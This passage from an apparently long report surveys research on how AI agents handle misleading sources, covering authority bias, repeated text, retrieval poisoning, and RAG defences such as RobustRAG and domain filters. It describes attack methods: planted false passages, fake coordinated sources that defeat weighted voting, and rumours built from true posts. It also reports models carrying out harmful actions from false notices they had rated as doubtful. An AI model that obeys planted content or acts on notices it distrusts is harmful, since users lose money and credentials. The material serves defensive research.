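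Training can remove much of the repetition effect. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to match the probabilities that the unchanged original gave when shown each of two conflicting tables once, even when the copy was shown one of them twice. With an added instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source contradicted an unattributed claim, and kept 72.5% of the model's original preference for the government source. The training examples included only newspapers and named people as sources, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source.

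This is encouraging, but the researchers trained only one small model, on short tables and forced choices. A model that learns to disregard repeated text may give too little weight to a result that two laboratories report independently. To learn which repetitions to ignore, it would need training examples of independent confirmation as well as copies.

### Borrowed authority and mixed evidence

An attacker may be able to change a model's answer by calling a false claim verified, without naming a source. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers the model had got right. GPT-5.4 was among the seven affected. In the five open models, the "verified"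 wording always worked better than a hedged suggestion. An agent that knows a museum's closing time could therefore change its answer because a web page describes another time as verified.

In most of the models, a wrong answer from a "verified source" was more persuasive than the same answer from a user who claimed expertise. The two effects also seem partly separate inside a model. Kumar and Chopra found patterns of internal activity that accompany each kind of endorsement and removed them one at a time. In three models, removing the pattern for sources cut deference to a wrong source by roughly 65 to 80 points, while removing the pattern for users cut it by no more than 11. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave it just as deferential to documents.

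In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma followed a misleading source 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as right 20% of the time, and 58.6% of the time when the figure was 90%. Trusting a source more because of its stated accuracy is good judgement if the figure is true, but on the web the page's own author may have supplied it.

Search results usually mix good and bad passages. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 74 questions it had answered correctly without documents, this time giving it three passages for each. With three Wikipedia passages, GPT-4o abandoned 28 of its correct answers, which is surprising. It abandoned 31 when one of the three passages was false, 34 when two were, and 42 when all three were. The Wikipedia passages had been retrieved automatically, and some may have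 been incomplete or irrelevant, so a good part of the damage came from poor evidence rather than lies. The sample is small, and a single false passage increased the number of abandoned answers by only three.

Even a model that answers a question consistently may change its answer when it sees misleading context. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. After they added misleading context, such as simulated colleagues who agreed on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%.

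### Doubting a message and acting on it

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested whether doubt stops a model from doing harm. They wrote 196 false notices on subjects such as payments, passwords and schedules. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and then a user asked it to use simulated tools to do what the notice required. The table shows how often the models carried out the harmful action.

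| Model | All notices, after rating | Notices rated 3 or lower | All notices, no rating step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 63% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 67% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 27% | 48% |

Most of the models usually went ahead even after giving a notice a low rating. Harmful actions were 15 points more common on average when models were not asked for a rating, so tests that ask for one first may make models look safer than they are in ordinary use.

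Gemini's actions depended more on the kind of request than on its own credibility ratings. It refused every false request for a payment or password, but acted on 48% of the false notices about practical arrangements, which it rated only 1.7 out of 7 on average. When the researchers added obvious signs of a scam to the notices, the models' ratings fell by about one point, but the rate of harmful actions fell by less than five percentage points.

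Much of the gap seems to come from models obeying the user. When users forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell by 46%, and the models acted on 27% of the notices they distrusted, down from 67%. The number of legitimate tasks they completed fell by a similar proportion. It is not obvious that a model should refuse a direct request to move a meeting because it doubts the notice, particularly when it cannot check. A good human assistant would probably raise the doubt first. The test did not distinguish models that acted silently from models that acted and warned the user, so the figures somewhat overstate the problem for low-stakes tasks.

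Training on examples of false notices reduced the harm, with side effects that varied between models. After a rating step, a Llama 3.1 8B trained this way acted on 27% of real scams and false claims, compared with 97% for a copy trained only on genuine notices. The trained Llama still completed 97% of legitimate requests. Gemma 2 9B improved even more, but completed only 84% of legitimate requests. Without the rating step, the trained Llama acted on 71% of the attacks, and its results varied considerably between training runs.

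A model can also overlook its own doubts when it writes an answer. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models an analyst's estimate of customer retention with a margin of error far too small for the sample. When the models reviewed the claim alone, each identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. The researchers then put the claim into a workplace conversation with three other sources. The five models whose reasoning they could read questioned the statistic in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often relied on the analyst anyway. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that "something seems off" about the analyst's figure of 49%. The other sources put retention at about 82%, but the model answered 52% to 55%.

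Telling a model to ignore a source doesn't fully work either. In *The SMeL Test*, models had to summarise two documents and ignore the unreliable one. When Reuters was the reliable source, the other document still influenced about 29% of GPT-4o's summaries and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. An agent's operator would therefore do better to remove a rejected page than to leave it in the agent's context with a low score.

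### Judging an argument by its author

Agents can also give too much weight to a source's name. Song and colleagues found that when an item from a website the agents preferred met one fewer of the user's requirements than an item from a disfavoured site, agents still chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. When the worse item came from the disfavoured site, they almost never chose it. Hiding the source weakened the preference.

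The problem is subtler with political arguments. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which AI systems rated the strength of texts on AI policy, German public debt and Swiss nuclear power, with only the supposed author's name changed. The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about American AI policy on a scale from 0 to 1 under the names of CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, and College Republicans, a student group.

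| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

A model that simply favoured College Republicans would have rated both texts higher under that name, by about the same amount. GPT-6 Sol did so only for the national security argument. The difference between the two gaps measures how far the effect of the author depends on the text:

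(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.301

Loi proposes that the model lowers its rating when an argument does not fit its supposed author. The model's written comments support this, since they included doubts about whether CODEPINK would make such a case. But the experiment did not vary fit separately from the source's familiarity or expertise. It also had no anonymous version, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or the other name raised it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed clear effects on some texts, while GPT-4o's effects were small on every text.

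An unexpected author can lower or raise a model's rating of an argument. In Loi's earlier, exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of an argument for Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.60 when it was attributed to Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, because her party usually favours public spending. In another run, the model raised its rating of an argument for loosening the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, reasoning that a fiscal conservative would need strong grounds to change position. Both inferences are understandable, but the model gave no rule for choosing between them. Each test put several authors into one conversation, so earlier ratings may have affected later ones.

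### When the source should matter

Loi argues that models shouldn't be told to ignore authors, because most of what models read is testimony, which readers can't check and must take partly on trust. If a herbicide manufacturer reports that its product harmed no dogs in a trial, an agent can't rerun the trial, so the manufacturer's record and interests are relevant evidence. If the manufacturer admits that the product does harm dogs, that deserves extra weight because the admission could reduce sales.

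That extra weight is justified only if the manufacturer really made the statement, the statement really harms its interests, and the agent has enough context to assess that harm. Loi adds that admitting a weakness is a well-known persuasive technique. An attacker could easily exploit a model that trusted every apparent confession, for example by posing on a forum as a guilt-stricken employee.

Knowing who made an argument adds little when the reader can check it. If the manufacturer calculates that a £12 bottle treats 300 square metres at 4p per square metre, the reader can check the arithmetic but still has to trust the manufacturer for the coverage figure. Many real arguments combine reasoning the agent can check with claims it has to take on trust, and Loi recommends judging the reasoning on its merits and considering the source only for those claims.

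Models can sometimes check a claim regardless of its source. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) found that models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher out of 7 when the prompt said they had written it than when it named another model as the author. Yet in the matched cases where an answer was wrong, all 34 model versions corrected it whichever author the prompt named. Being able to check a claim does not always protect a model, though. On 96 navigation puzzles that showed the full map and all the rewards, misleading directions lowered the success rate of Cohere's Command A by 19 points and that of GPT-4.1-mini by 14, compared with no directions.

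Loi proposes an "epistemic constitution", a public set of rules for how AI systems form and express beliefs. One option, which he calls Platonic, is to set a standard of correct reasoning in advance, under which the system ignores a claim's source by default. He prefers a Liberal constitution, which sets procedures that people engaged in a shared inquiry could not reasonably reject. Under its eight principles, a system should show its reasons, say where its claims come from, express suitable confidence, represent disagreements fairly, answer challenges, revise its policies for good reasons, resist manipulation through framing, and credit statements that their authors stand to lose by making. Four further habits help it judge a source: considering what the source would be expected to argue, what it would lose by arguing otherwise, whether the claim can be checked, and what the source is in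 a position to know.

Loi's main argument for the Liberal version is that nobody can list in advance what would be lost by every departure from an expected position. A critic could reply that detailed rules can also make room for testimony, and that they are easier to test. Loi accepts that two systems could follow his principles and reach different judgements, which would make it hard for an auditor to tell when one had broken them. A system could also infer a source's "expected position" from a stereotype, so he wants such expectations to rest on the source's documented commitments and record.

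Loi's most practical suggestion, which would work under either version, is that a system should judge separately how good an argument is, how credible its supposed author is, and whether that author really wrote it. GPT-6 Sol had some reason to doubt that CODEPINK wrote a national security argument, but that doubt is not a flaw in the argument. With separate judgements, a user could see the doubt and decide whether it matters. Loi leaves open how developers should build this into a model, and he has not tested whether it would make models' ratings more consistent.

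## Checking sources and combining their evidence

Models often fail to use what they know about a source, so developers can add a separate step that applies this knowledge. The agent can check important claims before it relies on them, or a program can combine the sources' answers by a fixed rule. In tests, these methods tend to work well when someone supplies accurate information about the sources, and less well when the agent has to produce it.

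### Fact-checking as a routine

Schlichtkrull proposes five steps that correspond to tasks in automated fact-checking. An agent could apply them to the seller who promises to refund 90% of a £100 airline ticket.

1. Choose which claims to check. The agent can skip claims that matter little or that it already has good reason to believe. The refund matters because the whole case for buying the ticket rests on it.
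2. Find evidence. The agent searches for other reports about the refund. Misleading claims often recur, so Schlichtkrull suggests consulting databases of published fact-checks too. Researchers who build fact-checking systems regard this as cheating, because nobody has checked a claim when it first appears, but an agent has no reason to hold back.
3. Criticise the sources. The agent looks into who runs the seller's website and who wrote the reports about it.
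4. Decide what to believe. The agent needs a rule for cases where it finds no evidence or the evidence conflicts.
5. Explain the decision. A user who knows why the agent rejected an offer has a chance of spotting a mistake. Schlichtkrull cites research in which explanations made people rely less blindly on AI, provided the explanations were easy to understand.

To see whether the results of such checks would change a model's behaviour, Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4, ten each about charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each one, a model doing research for a user finds a misleading text and has to say whether to pass it on. One text advertises CryptoVault Pro, an investment scheme with "consistent 8-12% monthly returns", which would turn the minimum investment of $5,000 into between about $12,600 and $19,500 in a year. Some versions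 of the prompt added a sentence refuting the text, a critical description of its source, or both. The table shows the share of misleading texts that five of the 19 models passed on.

| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
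| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

Source warnings worked better than fact-checks for all 19 models, perhaps because a fact-check disputes one claim while a warning casts doubt on the whole text. Larger models were not generally better at using either.

This is good evidence that models can use a clear warning, but it doesn't show that an agent could produce one. Schlichtkrull supplied the fact-checks and warnings, and the prompt introduced them with the word "However". All 60 texts were misleading, so a model that refused to pass on anything would have scored perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B rejected every text that came with a source warning, and it might also reject an honest text if the warning were mistaken.

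Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated fact-checkers in a 2024 competition correctly verified only 60% to 65% of real-world claims. Suppose such a system refuted 60% to 65% of the misleading texts and found nothing on the rest. GPT-4.1 would then pass on roughly 61% to 63% of all the misleading texts, compared with 90% without fact-checks and 45% with Schlichtkrull's. Newer fact-checkers should do better, but attackers can plant false pages where a fact-checker will look for evidence.

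A general instruction to be careful helped a little. The official prompt for Grok 3 on the social network X includes advice such as "do not blindly trust sources". With this prompt, the model passed on 65% of the texts, compared with 70% when Schlichtkrull removed the advice. The difference was larger when the model also had a fact-check (23% versus 34%), so the advice may mainly help a model use evidence it already has.

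### The arithmetic of conflicting sources

Once an agent has some idea of how reliable its sources are, probability theory determines how much weight each one deserves. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a herbicide is safe for dogs and has no initial reason to favour either answer, so the odds of "yes" are 1 to 1. If a source gives the right answer to such questions with probability r, and it says "yes", then:

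new odds of "yes" = old odds × r ÷ (1 − r)

A "yes" from a source multiplies the odds by some factor, and a "no" divides them by the same factor. That factor is 9 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one that is right 60% of the time. A source that is right half the time doesn't change the odds.

Suppose the 90% source says "yes" and several 60% sources say "no".

| Sources saying "no" | Odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
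|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 90% |
| Three independent sources | 9 ÷ 1.5³ = 2.67 | 73% |
| Six independent sources | 9 ÷ 1.5⁶ = 0.79 | 44% |
| Six copies of one source | 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 | 86% |

So an agent that always followed the best source would be wrong when six independent critics contradicted that source. Counting sources would also lead an agent astray, because it would side with three independent critics or with six copies of one. An agent can't tell the last two rows apart unless it checks where the six sources got their information.

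Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only if the sources are independent, meaning that one source's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Sources can be dependent even when their wording differs. Six gardening blogs that summarise the same press release in their own words count as one source. An attacker could also write all six blogs to fake agreement, and models readily treat such copies as independent confirmation.

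The formula also assumes that a source is equally reliable whichever answer is true, but a manufacturer with a product to sell is not. If it would call a safe herbicide safe 95% of the time and an unsafe one safe 80% of the time, its assurance that a herbicide is safe would raise the odds that it is safe by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.95 ÷ 0.80). An admission that the herbicide is unsafe would divide those odds by 4 (0.20 ÷ 0.05). This difference illustrates Loi's point about statements against interest.

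Independence matters even more when a question has many possible answers. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, describe a model in which a source's mistakes are spread evenly over n wrong answers. A source that is right with probability r then multiplies the odds of its answer against any one alternative by n × r ÷ (1 − r). Suppose a source that is right 90% of the time says a herbicide went on sale in 1998, three sources that are each right 60% of the time say 2003, and there are ten plausible wrong answers. The probability of 1998 is under 3% if the three are independent, because they would rarely all make the same mistake, but 79% if they are copies of one another. Fake crowds can therefore do the most damage on questions with many plausible answers, such as those about dates, prices and names.

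### A good record and a single lie

A source's reliability is an average over many claims, but an attacker can choose which claim to lie about. Suppose an online shop has been honest in 99% of its past statements and now lies about a refund. An agent that relied on the shop's record would put the odds that the claim is true at 99 to 1. Even if two independent sources that are each right 90% of the time contradicted the shop, the agent would still give the claim a 55% probability of being true.

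A source's good record can make its lies more effective. Schlichtkrull notes that financial fraudsters already build up a reputation for this purpose. An attacker might also hack an honest source's account to spread lies.

The agent can partly remedy this by limiting how much any single source counts when a lie would be profitable. If it never treated a source as more than 95% reliable on such a claim, the two critics would outweigh the source they contradict, and the probability that the refund was genuine would fall to 19%. However, the agent would then sometimes disbelieve an excellent source when two worse ones were wrong.

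### Estimating reliability from agreement

The arithmetic requires a figure for each source's reliability, but nobody has fact-checked most of the web. One solution is to estimate these figures from how often sources agree. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google wanted an alternative to judging websites by their links, since many gossip sites are popular but unreliable. Their method starts by assuming that every source is right 80% of the time. It uses this assumption and the sources' claims to estimate the probability that each claim is true, then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims. It repeats both calculations with the updated figures until they barely change.

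The team applied a version of this to 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web, and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. The software often misread pages, which could make a good site look bad. In one of the team's examples, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. Five extraction programs of varying quality read the pages and together reported each nationality 12 times. The team's model separates a page's errors from a program's errors by learning which programs tend to be right. Language models read far better than those programs, but an agent that misunderstands a page could still blame the publisher for its own mistake.

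Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, adapt the idea to language models. Their system puts a set of factual questions to a model, which answers each one several times, using a single source's documents each time. A second program discards answers that the documents don't support, and the system groups answers with the same meaning. The sources then vote. Each source's estimated reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning answer, and its weight in the next round is:

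weight = number of sources × estimated reliability − 1

In one example, two of six sources give November 2018 as the start of the eighth season of the television series *Shameless*, one gives November 2017, and three have no answer. A simple vote picks 2018. But the two sources for 2018 have estimated reliabilities of only 0.26 and 0.32, while the source for 2017 has 0.89. A vote weighted using these estimates favours 2017, the correct answer, by 4.34 to 1.48.

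The researchers also simulated nine sources, some of which told the truth 90% of the time and the others only 10%. Simple voting did much worse once more than four of the nine were mostly false, while the weighted system still performed well.

A coordinated attacker could still defeat a system like this because it begins with an unweighted vote. Suppose three of five sources are fakes that always agree, and the other two are honest sources that always disagree with them. The fakes win every question in the first round and receive a weight of 4 each. The honest sources receive −1 each, so an honest source's support counts against an answer. A cleverer attacker would have the fakes tell the truth about everything except the question that matters. All five sources would then have equal weight, and the lie would win by three votes to two.

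Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues describe setting the initial estimates from a trusted database of facts, which would stop the crude version of this attack but not the clever one. Detecting which sources copy from each other would help against both, but when Dong and colleagues wrote, nobody had managed to do this for billions of web sources.

Hwang and colleagues tested their method on two politicians and an X account that shares breaking news. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and had GPT-4o-mini answer it from the top 20 results on Google News. The estimated reliabilities were close to the true shares of accurate claims: 0.175 compared with 0.165 for one politician, 0.539 compared with 0.606 for the other, and 0.660 compared with 0.738 for the X account. This is encouraging, but the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the search results may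 have included reports of the verdicts the method was meant to reproduce. The verdicts on individual claims were less accurate for the X account (80%, compared with over 93% for the politicians) because fewer outlets had covered its recent posts. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialist subjects have the same problem.

### Credibility scores from a model

A language model can instead score what the agent retrieves. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores single statements, since a mostly accurate page may contain one planted falsehood. It breaks each document into short statements, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". A model then scores each statement's credibility from 0 to 10, based on whether the people and things in it exist and whether the claimed relationship between them is right. The system ranks statements by a weighted combination of relevance (0.4)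 and credibility (0.6), and links the best ones into a chain that answers the question.

The researchers tested it on three sets of questions that require several facts, adding one false document per question. In the "ideal" setting, they scored the genuine Wikipedia documents 10 and the false one 1, which effectively told the system which document was false. In the other setting, a model produced the scores. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers with Llama 3 8B. It also includes results for a much simpler method that writes each document's score in the prompt.

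| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no false document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary retrieval, one false document | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |
| ReliableRAG, model-made scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| Scores in the prompt, ideal | 48.4 | 30.7 | 20.1 |
| Scores in the prompt, model-made | 38.5 | 23.4 | 15.3 |

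ReliableRAG did better than the simple method whenever both used the same kind of score. But the simple method with ideal scores beat ReliableRAG with model-generated scores on all three sets of questions. For a developer using a model like this one, more accurate scores would therefore help at least as much as a more sophisticated way of using them.

Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger model would presumably produce better scores. A more serious problem is that the scoring model relies on what it learned in training. It can recognise that Albert Einstein wasn't the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, but its training included nothing about a shop that opened last week. Hwang and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier system, since retrieval is meant to supply information the model lacks.

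### Separate answers and a vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that doesn't score sources. The model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, usually ten, and replies "I don't know" if a passage doesn't help. A false passage can then corrupt only one of these answers, whereas in an ordinary prompt it could influence how the model reads everything else.

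For multiple-choice questions, the final answer is the most common of the separate answers. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest." One version of RobustRAG therefore counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword, drops the rare keywords, and has the model write a final answer from the rest without seeing the passages again. With ten answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two to be kept. If one planted passage claims that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain, "Fuji" appears in only one answer and is dropped.

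This design lets the researchers prove that some answers are safe, whatever the attacker writes. Suppose an attacker gets one passage into the top ten, pushing out the lowest-ranked honest one. If the leading answer among the nine remaining honest passages is at least two votes ahead, one malicious vote can't change the winner. More generally, the answer is safe if its lead is greater than the number of malicious passages.

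With the model Mistral 7B and one malicious passage, RobustRAG could guarantee correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions about the news. For open questions about the news, its keyword version answered 71% correctly without an attack and could guarantee correct answers to 38%. It did much better than this guarantee against an actual attack. When the researchers planted a false passage, RobustRAG answered 72% of the open questions correctly, while ordinary retrieval answered 16%.

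The guarantee requires useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones, so it fails when an attacker controls five passages out of ten. Xiang and colleagues argue that few attackers could take over that many of the top search results. This is reasonable for a widely covered topic such as the height of Mount Everest, but not for one that few other people have written about, such as which technology journalist can eat the most hot dogs. Schlichtkrull also notes that false documents from different sources often cluster. And because RobustRAG counts passages, it treats six websites run by one attacker as six separate votes.

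Answering from each document separately works especially poorly for questions that require several documents. In *DRNOISE*, no single record named the right supplier, but the false document plainly named the wrong one. A model that read each document alone would tend to answer "I don't know" for every true record, so the only vote would come from the false one. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest breaking harder questions into parts. Reading passages in small groups also helps a little, but it leaves fewer votes, so the guarantee covers fewer questions.

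Later systems try to combine such guarantees with information about the sources. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses signals such as search rank to decide which documents to keep, and offers provable protection under certain assumptions. Xiang and colleagues had deliberately ignored rank because attackers can manipulate it. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, RobustRAG did worse than a simple vote between sources when the sources varied in quality, which gives some support for using reliability in some form. Tests of these defences still tend to assume a weak attacker. By default, *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves eight passages and makes one of them malicious (20%, rounded down).

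### True statements that support a false conclusion

All these methods check for false statements or bad sources. An attacker can avoid using either by selecting true statements and arranging them to imply a claim that isn't in any of them. Hu, He and colleagues tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), using 1,090 false or unverified rumours from Twitter about six public events.

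Three AI agents produced each set of posts. The first chose true material and wrote a story that made the rumour seem plausible, the second divided the story into short posts and ordered them, and the third checked the posts against the original records and requested revisions. Another model then read the posts, reported what it concluded, and judged whether they supported the rumour.

One rumour was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. The posts placed him at the scene near the start of the attack and later reported his death. Neither fact shows who died first, but the model accepted the rumour after stating 92% confidence in its reading of the posts. In another case, posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

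Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure, with its elaborate preparation, succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single agent working from one prompt. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the leading models of 2026, which may accept fewer rumours.

Adding more judges hardly helped. Hu and colleagues had five copies of a model read the same posts and vote, and the majority still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate judge that saw the posts and all five reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. Five copies of a model that read the same posts are not independent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the odds formula would suggest.

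Fact-checking the conclusion might catch this kind of deception, but fact-checking the posts can't, because they are true. The models in this experiment could see only the posts, whereas an agent with a search tool could look for a direct report of who died first. Searching won't help when an event is too recent for such a report to exist, which is when rumours spread most easily.

An agent could also check whether the evidence establishes the conclusion. Removing the most persuasive post changed a model's verdict from true to false in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% for removing a random post. But an agent can't make this check by looking for highly persuasive posts, because well-supported stories contain them too.

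Hu and colleagues therefore built a monitor in which a model labels each post by whether it would prove the claim if accurate, only makes the claim plausible, counts against it, or is irrelevant. The monitor warns the agent if the posts strongly promote a claim but none would prove it. For example, posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers make it plausible that an airport has closed, but a quotation from the official closure notice would prove it.

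The monitor raised an alarm for 91.1% of the misleading sets of posts and only 4.4% of ordinary chronological reports about the same events. But when the researchers used the same techniques to promote true claims, it found a post that proved the claim in only 38.8% of cases, partly because it can't detect proof that depends on combining several posts. It could therefore cast doubt on up to about 60% of these true claims.

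Four models were more accurate in deciding which claims to accept when they had the monitor's warnings and a new option to answer "uncertain". Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points and was highest, at 68.3% to 76.8%, on versions of the events with invented names. But 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, so a model that accepted no claims would have scored 66.4%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the models being more cautious in general.

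### The cost of checking

Extra checks take time and money. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. It answers from ten passages separately, but each prompt is short, so the process takes much less than ten times as long. Jiang and colleagues reduce the delay by scoring statements in advance. This suits a fixed library better than the open web, where an agent would have to score new pages while the user waited.

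Consulting every source is far more expensive than consulting a few reliable, relevant ones, and it is rarely necessary. With 1,000 simulated sources, Hwang and colleagues' full system made 1,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini per question, which cost 9.6 cents, and answered 78.0% correctly. A cheaper version went down the list from the most reliable source and stopped after finding four with relevant information. It made fewer than nine calls on average, cost less than a tenth of a cent, and answered 76.8% correctly. Using the four most reliable sources regardless of relevance reduced accuracy to 68.9%.

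Schlichtkrull's first step is meant to keep costs down by reserving thorough checks for the claims that need them. A rough estimate of what a check is worth is:

value of a check = chance the claim is false × chance the check would reveal this × loss avoided

Suppose 2% of refund offers like the one above are fraudulent, each fraud would lose the user £90, and a check catches 60% of them. The check is then worth about £1.08 per offer on average. That would pay for many searches, though this figure excludes losses from wrongly rejecting genuine offers. A similar check on a museum's opening hours would be worth much less, unless the user was about to travel a long way to visit.

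Sometimes a lack of time limits an agent's checks more than a lack of money. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, models without help relayed 99.5% of the fake charity appeals, more than in any other category. People give most just after a disaster, when there may be no reliable reports about a new charity. The US Federal Trade Commission recommends finding out who is behind a campaign and searching for where its photographs came from, but current fact-checking systems are weak at both. An agent that can't complete these checks in time could suggest that the user give to an established charity instead.

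## Restricting an agent to a list of sources

Checking sources one at a time is slow, and agents often do it badly, so a developer may prefer to choose the permitted sites in advance. The protection depends on whether software enforces the list, and the agent can't answer questions that the permitted sites don't cover.

### Where a list takes effect

Suppose a developer wants a gardening agent to use only two websites, a horticultural society's and a university's. The simplest method is to put this restriction in the prompt, but the restriction then holds only if the model follows it in every search.

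*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measures how much asking a model to prefer certain sources changes what it cites. The researchers tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, ahead of Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks. The service's prompt listed trusted domains for the model to prefer but did not restrict it to them. The researchers put 287 questions to Gemini 3 Pro with and without the prompt's advice on choosing sources. The advice raised the share of citations that went to listed domains from 12% to 21%, so about four in five still went elsewhere. A firmer instruction might work better, but the model could still depart from it.

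A developer can also put the restriction into the search query. Many search engines accept "site:" followed by an address and return only pages from that site. In *Restricting Responses API Web Search to Specific Domains*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from before the company offered a filter, one developer reported that this seemed to work. A model that writes its own queries can leave the restriction out, so software has to add it to every query to guarantee that it is included.

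The third method filters the results before the model reads them, so the model can't depart from this restriction either. A search engine that looks only at permitted sites can fill the results page from them, but software that searches the entire web and then discards everything off the list may have very little left. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the search engines behind ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek typically return fewer than 30 results. Those results often come from a few favoured sites, which differ between products. A good gardening site that an engine rarely favours might never reach the filter.

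Finally, software can check each address when the agent tries to open a page. This covers pages the agent didn't find by searching. A user may paste in a link, or a permitted page may link to an unlisted one. Developers set the list separately for each of Anthropic's tools, so restricting only the search tool leaves the page-opening tool unrestricted.

None of these methods removes what the model learned in training. If neither gardening site mentions a certain herbicide, the model may answer from memory, which could include text from any source.

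### What the developers' filters match

Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity sell search tools with built-in filters. The table draws on Anthropic's *Server tools* and OpenAI's *Web search*. For Perplexity, it draws on the documentation of TanStack, a software project that connects other companies' models to Perplexity's search.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | No fixed number, but a very long list can make a search fail | 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains | 20 entries |
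| Allowlist and blocklist together | No | The text offers one or the other, but the sample code sets both | No |
| What an entry can name | A domain, a subdomain or, for searches, a path | A domain | A domain, a path or a top-level domain |

A subdomain is a named part of a domain, such as docs.example.com within example.com. A path is the part of the address after the domain, such as /blog in example.com/blog. A top-level domain is the last part of the domain name, so a single .gov entry could cover every US government site.

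Anthropic and OpenAI both automatically include the subdomains of any listed domain. This saves effort, but it can also admit pages made by people unrelated to the domain's owner. The fake Wells Fargo login page that Perplexity recommended was hosted on Google's free website builder, so an allowlist containing google.com would have admitted it.

Paths allow finer control, such as allowing a newspaper's news section but not its opinion pages. Anthropic's search tool matches paths, but its page-opening tool matches only domains, and an entry with a path never matches anything there. If a developer blocks newspaper.com/opinion, those pages stay out of the search results, but the agent can still open one if it finds a link to it. If a developer allows only newspaper.com/news, the agent can find the news pages but can't open them.

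OpenAI's filter works only in its newer programming interface, the Responses API, but some products still use the older one. OpenAI's Agents API applies no filter unless the developer sets one.

Filters may also let blocked sites through. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the model's sources in 13 of 213 tests, and in other runs 5 or 65 times. Someone who replied could not reproduce the problem, and the developer did not see it again in the next two or three runs. One unexplained report is weak evidence of a general fault, but OpenAI gives developers the full list of addresses the model consulted, so they can easily compare it with the filter.

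### Who compiles the lists

Few developers want to judge thousands of websites themselves, and they can start from existing ratings.

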